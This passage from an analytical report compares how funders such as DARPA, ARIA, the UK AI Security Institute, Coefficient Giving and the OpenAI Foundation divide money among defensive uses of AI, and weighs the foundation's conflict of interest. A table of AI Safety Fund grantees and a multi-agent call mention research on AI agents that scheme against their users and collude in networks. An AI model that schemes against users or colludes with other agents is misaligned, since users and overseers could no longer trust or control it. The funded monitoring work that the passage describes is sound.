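Announced health awards are thus about 19 times the one known resilience award, or two and a half times the $130 million. The first ratio is probably misleading because it partly reflects how much each program publishes, and some grantees in biosecurity and cybersecurity may prefer not to advertise their work. If TMTPost's $1 billion includes all the health grants and the 2026 community grants, up to about $625 million remains for resilience, jobs and everything else. Resilience could have received nearly all of that or almost none.

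Staffing may have slowed the program. In August the OpenAI Foundation was hiring for more than 20 roles, including a head of grant operations and a chief of staff for resilience. In late November its careers page still advertised a director of biological partnerships and program officers for model safety and AI resources. Coefficient Giving had more experienced staff and still found that staff time was its main limit, so a new foundation trying to spend $1 billion in a year would surely have the same problem.

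### Community grants and company grants

The best-documented part of the foundation's giving is the People-First AI Fund, which helps nonprofits use AI or take part in decisions about it. This is not defensive work. In December 2025 the fund awarded $40.5 million to 208 community organizations. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes a second set of grants worth $9.5 million, mostly in health. One went to Dollar For, which helps patients get hospital bills forgiven, and another to Every Cure, which looks for new uses for existing drugs.

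Nearly 3,000 organizations applied to the first open call, and about 7% won grants in the main round, averaging $195,000. A second fund, for community services, arts and local journalism, awarded $50 million to 163 nonprofits in October 2026, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). The foundation can evidently publish applicant numbers and lists of winners, which makes their absence for the resilience program more noticeable.

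In October the foundation also announced a $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation to help cities improve public services with AI. That money isn't for resilience either, and the total does not show how much each partner will pay.

OpenAI the company makes its own grants, which are easy to confuse with the foundation's. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 independent projects in August. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research* reports that one recipient, the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, will build an international system for sharing information about biological threats from AI. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the company also offered vetted developers and US government partners access to a specialized biology model. Both efforts are relevant to biological defense, but they don't show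 how the foundation ranks its priorities.

### The conflict of interest

The foundation controls OpenAI, one of the companies whose products create the risks it wants to reduce, and nearly all its wealth depends on OpenAI's success. It might therefore prefer to fund protection against hackers and terrorists over work that could restrict OpenAI's products or slow their development. This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith, because a program officer might find it easier to win approval for an outbreak detector than for a harsh study of ChatGPT.

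Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that people focus on whether OpenAI's wealth serves a charitable purpose, but that it is equally important whether the product itself serves humanity. On that view, even generous grants could not make up for a harmful product.

A commenter on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* went further, arguing that AI companies had "heavily captured" the field of AI safety over the past decade. The commenter said that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including the commenter, to behave with less integrity. This claim is more about people than grants, but large grants would create many more such ties.

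The foundation replies that it is a separate nonprofit corporation that "operates independently in support of its charitable mission". The two organizations are legally separate, but in practice the separation is limited. Observer describes Taylor as chair of both OpenAI and the foundation, and Zaremba and several other senior staff came from the company. The AI Resources team will also manage a partnership with the company to obtain models and computing power for grantees. If the foundation pays for these, charitable money becomes OpenAI's revenue. If the company donates them, grantees may come to depend on a firm they ought to be able to criticize. But the job advertisement says the team will also deal with other suppliers, which would reduce both problems.

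Defenders can also argue that the foundation's control of OpenAI is an advantage, since most charities can only ask an AI company to behave better, while this one can require it. The OpenAI Foundation says that its Safety and Security Committee governs safety practices across all of OpenAI, including the for-profit company. In 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to its board and this committee. OpenAI (2025) presented the new structure as a way to give the nonprofit unprecedented resources while the company raised the capital it needed. The committee's authority answers the charge that the foundation has no influence over the product, but it does not show that the foundation will choose grants impartially, and its financial interest in the company could also affect how firmly it uses its control.

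SecureBio had to deal with the problem directly, because one of its divisions evaluates AI models from OpenAI and other companies. The grant pays only for its detection division. SecureBio told the foundation that the money would not influence what it says about any company's models, and says the foundation fully agreed. This is a sensible precaution, but both divisions belong to the same organization, which presumably wants the grant renewed. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project had a stronger safeguard, because the AI Security Institute chose the projects.

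The foundation's stated priorities somewhat weaken the critics' case. Independent testing of models and research on young people could produce findings that embarrass OpenAI, and a funder that cared only about the company's interests would have left them out. Biosecurity is also a natural choice for a funder that doesn't control an AI developer, as Coefficient Giving's growing budget shows. But the only award whose recipient and amount are public is for detecting outbreaks, which creates little conflict with OpenAI's business. A large grant to a group that tests OpenAI's models and is free to publish its findings would be much stronger evidence of independence.

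## How the programs rank defensive uses of AI when compared

Across the seven programs, cyber defense ranks first among the defensive uses of AI, in both money promised and money granted. Epistemic tools come far behind, and nobody can trace any sum to coordination tools alone. This ranking is tentative because all the cyber money with a public amount came from two agencies, and one of their calls could count under another heading. The OpenAI Foundation has also promised far more than the other funders combined but hasn't announced how it will divide the money.

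### The seven programs side by side

| Program | Class of work | Committed | Awarded | Applicants | Awards | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Launch Sequence | Mixed | $10,000 a plan, no total | Not published | Not published | At least 17 plans | Open call |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Cyber defense | $30.9m | $29.5m | 42 teams in the semifinal | 17 prizes to 10 teams | Contest finished in 2025 |
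| Safeguarded AI | Verification, cyber defense | £59m ($79m) | Not published | Not published | At least 45 | Running until late 2027 |
| AI Security Institute, three schemes | Mostly safety research on AI | £40.5m ($54m) | Up to £31m ($42m), without the Challenge Fund | Over 1,100, without the Challenge Fund | 80, without the Challenge Fund | No successor announced |
| Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning | Epistemic and coordination tools | $25,000–50,000 a fellow | About $0.75–1.5m | Not published | Reportedly 30 | Finished in 2025 |
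| AI forecasting and reasoning call | Mostly epistemic tools | $8–10m, later cut | Not published | Not published | Not published | Fund closed in March |
| AI resilience | Biological and cyber defense, safety research on AI, young people | Part of $25bn | $17.2m known | No known open call | 1 known | Active |

Sums in pounds are converted to dollars at $1.34 to the pound, the rate implied by OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project ($7.5 million, or £5.6 million according to the AI Security Institute). Business Today equates the project's £27 million with $34 million, a rate of $1.26, which would lower the British figures by about 6% but leave every ranking below unchanged. DARPA's commitment includes the $1.4 million for adoption but excludes ARPA-H's $20 million, which may overlap with the prizes.

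Of the seven programs, only the AI Security Institute's schemes have published the numbers of both applications and awards for ordinary grants, so outsiders can't compare success rates across the programs.

### Three rankings

Ranking the classes of work requires splitting some programs. ARIA's £20 million cybersecurity call counts as cyber defense, and its £35.7 million for general proof tools counts as verification. The Alignment Project and the Challenge Fund count as safety research on AI. Most of the Systemic Safety Grants fit none of the six classes, so only the six projects on AI systems and the one defensive tool count. The table excludes the $25 billion because the foundation has not divided it.

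| Class of work | Committed | Awarded | Later decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defense | $58m | $56–67m, partly estimated | ARIA made it the main application; OpenAI Foundation added it |
| Verification | $48m | Up to $24m | ARIA moved £18m into tools |
| Safety research on AI | $43m | Up to $38m | Alignment Project nearly doubled, then postponed its second round; ARIA canceled a phase |
| Epistemic tools | $9–12m | Under $2m known | Coefficient Giving closed its fund |
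| Biological defense | No separate sum | $17m | OpenAI Foundation kept it as a priority |
| Coordination tools | No separate sum | None known | None |

Prizes, grants and stipends measure different things, so only large differences between the rows mean much. The $5 million gap between verification and safety research is too small to matter, and their order reverses when they are ranked by awards instead of commitments. The figure for ARIA's cybersecurity awards is an estimate based on eight projects at its advertised rates.

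Judged by later funding decisions, cyber defense and verification rank highest, because ARIA gave up other plans to expand them. Biological defense ranks next, though a program with one public award has had little to renew or cancel. The evidence for safety research is mixed. Epistemic tools rank last among the classes that received money, because the largest program for them closed before announcing any grants. DARPA did not hold a second contest, but it had never planned one.

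ARIA's cybersecurity call could equally count as verification, because its teams work by mathematical proof. Counting it there would put verification first, with about $75 million in commitments, and drop cyber defense to $31 million, behind safety research. The ranking by awards changes in the same way. Cyber defense's first place therefore reflects funding to protect software, partly by proving it correct.

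Including the OpenAI Foundation could change the order even more. One percent of its $25 billion would be $250 million, more than all the commitments in the table combined. The other six programs have no separate commitment for biological defense, but it would easily rank first if it received that one percent and the other classes received nothing from the foundation. The $130 million in resilience grants that the foundation was finalizing in June would have a smaller effect. If the foundation divided this money equally among its four areas, biological defense, cyber defense and safety research would each gain about $33 million, and cyber defense would still rank first.

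Biology also ranks low because of which programs are in the comparison. Coefficient Giving appears only through its forecasting call, although its biosecurity commitments passed $150 million in 2026. Two grants to SecureBio in Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* list total $7.4 million, almost as much as the low end of the forecasting call's whole budget. But not every grant on the list is for a use of AI. One provides $754,525 for a University of Pretoria study of far-UVC, a kind of light that can disinfect air.

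### Why cyber defense received more than epistemic tools

Programs have committed at least five times as much money to cyber defense as to epistemic tools. The ratio for known awards is more than thirty to one, but that figure excludes any grants Coefficient Giving made before or after closing its fund, so the commitments are the safer comparison.

Differences in cost per project explain a good part of the funding gap. ARIA offered each team building secure software about $3.4–4.7 million, while Coefficient Giving expected a typical forecasting grant to be at most $1 million. At $1 million each, Coefficient Giving's planned budget would have paid for 8 to 10 forecasting projects, about as many as the eight ARIA chose, and smaller grants would have allowed more. Cost doesn't explain why Coefficient Giving then cut the budget, since a cheap program is easier to keep.

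The funders' missions also affect the ranking. DARPA is a military agency, so it has an obvious reason to defend software but little reason to improve public debate. Without DARPA's contest, cyber defense would still have more than twice the commitments of epistemic tools. That remaining lead comes entirely from ARIA, which wants exact specifications, and it would be hard to write one for what makes an argument good.

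Other backers probably have the opposite effect, since companies' own interest in cyber defense gives other funders less reason to pay for it. The two government agencies whose spending makes up the cyber total funded it anyway, but similar private interest in epistemic tools may have led Coefficient Giving to spend less on them.

The supply of applicants is harder to judge, and may become harder still. In its Launch Sequence call, IFP expects AI agents to produce a glut of mediocre grant proposals and asks for application processes that can withstand it. If IFP is right, success rates will fall in every field for reasons unrelated to priorities, and rates from 2024 will be a poor benchmark for later calls.

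The gap between fields is much smaller in IFP's own list of suggested projects. Under security, it gives four examples for cyber defense, three for biological defense, three for verification and evaluation, and two for alignment and control. Epistemic integrity has three and coordination has two. Some of the cyber examples, such as secure computing clusters for advanced AI, would protect AI itself. Listing ideas requires no trade-offs, so the list is weak evidence of what IFP would fund. But it shows that the large funding gaps need not result from a lack of ideas.

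### Three smaller calls

The seven programs are a small sample, and a few large budgets dominate it. Three smaller calls provide a rough check on the pattern, and cyber defense does not clearly lead in them.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, awards $4.5–5.5 million a year, according to its *Request for Proposals* on security technologies. Its AI safety program covers four areas: automating research and forecasting, security, safe interaction among AI agents, and brain technology that could help make AI safer. Foresight does not publish a budget for each area. Grants typically range from $10,000 to more than $300,000, and researchers can apply every quarter.

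Foresight's program asks for almost every class of work. Under security, it wants AI that finds vulnerabilities, formal proofs for critical systems, and cryptography that lets people audit AI without exposing private data. Under the other areas, it has invited proposals for forecasting systems, AI mediators, and agents that negotiate mutually beneficial agreements. At least one grantmaker therefore explicitly makes coordination tools a funding priority.

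The security projects Foresight gives as examples differ from its wish list. One studies threats to the cryptographic protection of AI, one tests how well language models attack computer systems, one trains security professionals to protect company chatbots, and one is a database of AI security incidents. All four concern the dangers or security of AI systems, and none is a tool that uses AI to find or patch flaws in ordinary software. Foresight doesn't name the recipients or the sums they received, so these examples may not represent where most of the money went. By October 2025 it was changing the program's focus and planned to fund only a few exceptional projects in that autumn's round.

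The AI Safety Fund is better documented. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, names 11 recipients in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. They were chosen from over 100 proposals and shared more than $5 million in 2025, a little over $450,000 each on average. The calls covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, tests of AI agents, and synthetic content such as deepfakes.

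| Recipient | Project | Class, judging by the title |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Monitors for AI agents that scheme against their users | Safety research on AI |
| California Institute of Technology | BioSentinel, AI to detect "protein mimetic" biological threats | Biological defense |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of AI agents | Safety research on AI |
| Faculty AI | Automated attacks on AI to test for biosecurity risks | Safety research on AI |
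| FAR.AI | The gap between language models' safety and their adversaries | Safety research on AI |
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI that designs experiments | Safety research on AI |
| Morgan State University | People's performance in cybersecurity with and without AI | Possibly cyber defense |
| Nemesys Insights | A benchmark, probably for industrial control systems, and a study of how much AI helps people | Safety research on AI |
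| SecureBio | Tests of whether AI agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm | Safety research on AI |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Tests of cyber risks from agents that operate computers | Safety research on AI |
| University of Toronto | How sanctions regulate groups of AI agents | Safety research on AI |

Three of these projects are about cybersecurity and at least three are about biology. But if the projects succeeded, nine would make AI itself safer, one would improve biological defense, and one might improve cyber defense. Anyone comparing funders by the names of their calls would badly overestimate the money for defensive AI here. The same problem could affect the OpenAI Foundation's future grants, since a test of whether a chatbot can help build a virus could easily be listed under "bio-resilience".

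The third call is for safety research on groups of AI agents that belong to different people or companies. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic research funder, runs it jointly with the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind, Google.org and ARIA. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* asks for ways to study how such groups behave, to build infrastructure that lets agents interact safely, and to monitor and control large agent networks. It warns of collusion, conflict and instability that tests of a single agent would miss.

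Applicants could request up to $300,000, or $300,000 to $1 million for more ambitious work, over one to two years. Applications closed on August 8, 2026, and decisions were due that autumn. The call does not include a total budget, and no recipients had been chosen when it opened. Schmidt Sciences funds long projects in yearly gifts and does not guarantee the later ones, so it could end up paying less than the amount awarded.

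Most of this research would make AI systems safer. But part of the call draws on ARIA's idea of infrastructure that could let agents make secure contracts without an intermediary. If agents used it to settle deals for people, it would be a coordination tool. Funders may therefore pay for coordination tools under the heading of AI safety, which would partly explain why these tools seem to receive no funding elsewhere.

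The smaller calls are only weak evidence that epistemic tools rank low, since two of them barely cover the subject. They are stronger evidence that safety research is a priority, since it dominates the only full list of recipients. Cyber defense is a popular subject in these calls, but it still leads in funding only because of DARPA and ARIA.

### Shared people and backers

The seven programs' advisers, staff and money overlap a great deal, so their similar priorities are weaker evidence than they would be if each funder had reached its conclusions independently.

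Kathleen Fisher moved from DARPA to ARIA, the two agencies that account for the entire cyber total. Because they have shared a senior leader, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected agencies would be. This doesn't show that she chose cybersecurity for both, since ARIA's program directors wrote the case for the change.

IFP also lists Fisher on the advisory panel for The Launch Sequence, with Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the OpenAI Foundation's resilience program, and Matt Clifford, ARIA's founding chair. Another member, Tom Kalil, heads Renaissance Philanthropy, which backs the Alignment Project and administers OpenAI's grant to it. People have moved between programs too. Jacob Trefethen went from Coefficient Giving to the OpenAI Foundation, and Caleb Watney from IFP to Coefficient Giving.

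The programs also share funders. The Alignment Project lists ARIA, OpenAI, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Microsoft among its backers. All of these except ARIA also supported the AI Safety Fund, and ARIA and Schmidt Sciences both back the multi-agent call. The Meridian Institute managed the AI Safety Fund until the institute began winding down in 2025. Observer reports that OpenAI's nonprofit gave the fund $1 million in 2024, one of the nonprofit's few earlier AI safety grants.

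Some recipients also appear repeatedly, such as SecureBio, which has won money from the OpenAI Foundation, Open Philanthropy and the AI Safety Fund. It may be the best group in its field, but each grant also makes the next one easier to win. Funders in a small field with a few trusted organizations will agree even if they don't consult each other.

Agreement among funders is weaker evidence when their judgments are correlated. By a standard formula, if the judgments of n funders have an average correlation of ρ, their average is about as informative as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent funders. With seven funders and a hypothetical correlation of 0.5, that is 1.75 independent funders. The true correlation is unknown, and funders may agree because they share expertise rather than because they copy each other. Still, counting how many of the seven support cyber defense would greatly exaggerate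 the evidence.

Programs with overlapping people and interests still disagree. Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation share a former senior employee and an interest in biosecurity, but only Coefficient Giving set up a program for forecasting tools, which it later closed. People at ARIA and the OpenAI Foundation advise IFP, but this has not yet led to a published plan for a coordination tool.

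### Attention and money

Headlines tend to feature the largest promise. *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026) presents Zaremba's new job as a "$25 billion 'AI resilience' bet", although the sum also covers medical research. The $25 billion is more than 1,400 times the only resilience award whose amount is public. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays a New York Times report on the foundation's wealth. The foundation gave away about 0.025% of that $167 billion in 2025, a low percentage that is less surprising because it started the year with only about $14 million on hand.

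Cyber defense received much attention in 2026. In late August, more than 100 companies and organizations signed OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. Kumari notes in *Another AI open letter arrives* that, unlike most earlier warnings, the letter gave each group of organizations its own tasks. But organizations could sign it without spending anything, and many signatories, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products and would profit if others followed their advice.

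OpenAI committed a larger sum a few days later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* reports that the company promised subsidized access to its security tools, along with training and technical help. The first users would be American water utilities, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community banks and nonprofits. These resemble the poorly resourced organizations that Zaremba wants the foundation to protect, so the company's effort may reduce the need for its own foundation's help.

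The Drop Times' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment* makes clear that the $1 billion is subsidized access rather than a grant fund, and its value depends on the prices OpenAI sets. It is therefore not comparable to the awards above. Open-source maintainers can register interest, but OpenAI had not defined which independent projects would qualify. The company has a commercial interest in subsidized users because some may later pay full price.

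Much less cash is available for the same cause. In March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. That is one-eightieth of the value of the access OpenAI later promised, and about an eighth of what The Great Refactor alone would cost. The companies were evidently concerned about open-source software, but not enough to pay for a project of that size.

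Legislation has favored science instead. The two bills that IFP connected with its 2025 plans came from X-Labs and *The Replication Engine*, and neither is mainly about defense. Lawmakers may find it easier to support faster research than to explain the threat from memory errors. They can also protect critical systems through existing agencies and budgets, so the lack of a new bill on cyber defense is weak evidence that they don't care about it.

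Ranking the uses by adoption gives yet another order. The most widely used product in this comparison is probably an epistemic tool, X's AI writer of Community Notes, which reached a huge audience quickly because X already owned the platform. DARPA and ARPA-H had to offer the finalists money to get free systems into use. Adoption depends on who controls the place where people would use a tool, so the amount of grant or prize money doesn't reliably show how much demand there is for a tool or how many people will use it.

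### Value or ease of scoring?

Cyber defense may rank first because funders think it matters most, or because they can tell when it works. It is easy to test whether a program crashes on a given input or whether a proof checker accepts a proof, but nobody has an equally simple test for whether an AI mediator prevented a war.

A funder that values two fields equally can still support far more proposals in the field that is easier to judge. In an invented example, the true worth of proposals in both fields averages 50 points, with a standard deviation of 10, and the funder supports any proposal it expects to be worth at least 60. The funder sees only a review score s, so its best estimate of a proposal's worth is 50 + k(s − 50), where k is the reliability of the reviews. These estimates have a standard deviation of 10√k. If they are normally distributed, about 15% of proposals reach 60 when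 k = 0.9, but only about 3% do when k = 0.3, because the funder discounts high scores that may be due to chance.

Much of the record on cybersecurity funding fits this explanation. DARPA could offer large prizes because the organizers planted flaws and knew how many each system should find. A prize for negotiation would need judges to decide who had negotiated best, and losing teams would dispute the result. ARIA pays only for software whose security a team can prove. Both agencies chose the part of cybersecurity that is easiest to score, and neither program funds defenses against phishing.

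A preference for measurable results does not by itself explain which uses received funding. Coefficient Giving closed its forecasting program even though it could score forecasters exactly, more easily than DARPA could judge a patch. The Alignment Project awarded £27 million to alignment research, which is far harder to score.

The measurement explanation can explain how funders treated forecasting if the benefit they wanted was better decisions rather than accuracy itself. Even supporters of the field had trouble pointing publicly to any decisions that forecasting had improved, whereas a repaired flaw is useful in itself once people install the patch. But this doesn't explain the money for alignment, where funders also have trouble showing that a project reduced the danger. They seem willing to accept weak measurement when they consider a risk serious enough.

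ARIA and the OpenAI Foundation both turned to cyber defense in 2026, after AI had become much better at finding flaws. This is the best evidence that funders value cyber defense for its own sake. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published that October, describes a "defender's window" before advanced attack tools become widely available. Fear of such attacks explains both shifts better than a sudden improvement in scoring does. OpenAI's warning is weaker evidence than ARIA's decision to drop another set of projects, because OpenAI also sells cyber tools.

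The British Budget is also evidence against ease of measurement as the main cause of funders' priorities. In it, the government promised more for biosecurity than for its vulnerability center and the first phase of Cyber Shield together, although prevented outbreaks are much harder to count than repaired flaws. Fear of AI-assisted attacks therefore probably explains why funders turned to cyber defense, while ease of scoring explains why DARPA and ARIA paid for patches and proofs rather than protection against phishing. The cause of the gap between cyber defense and coordination tools is less certain, because no funder in the comparison has published how it judged proposals in both areas.
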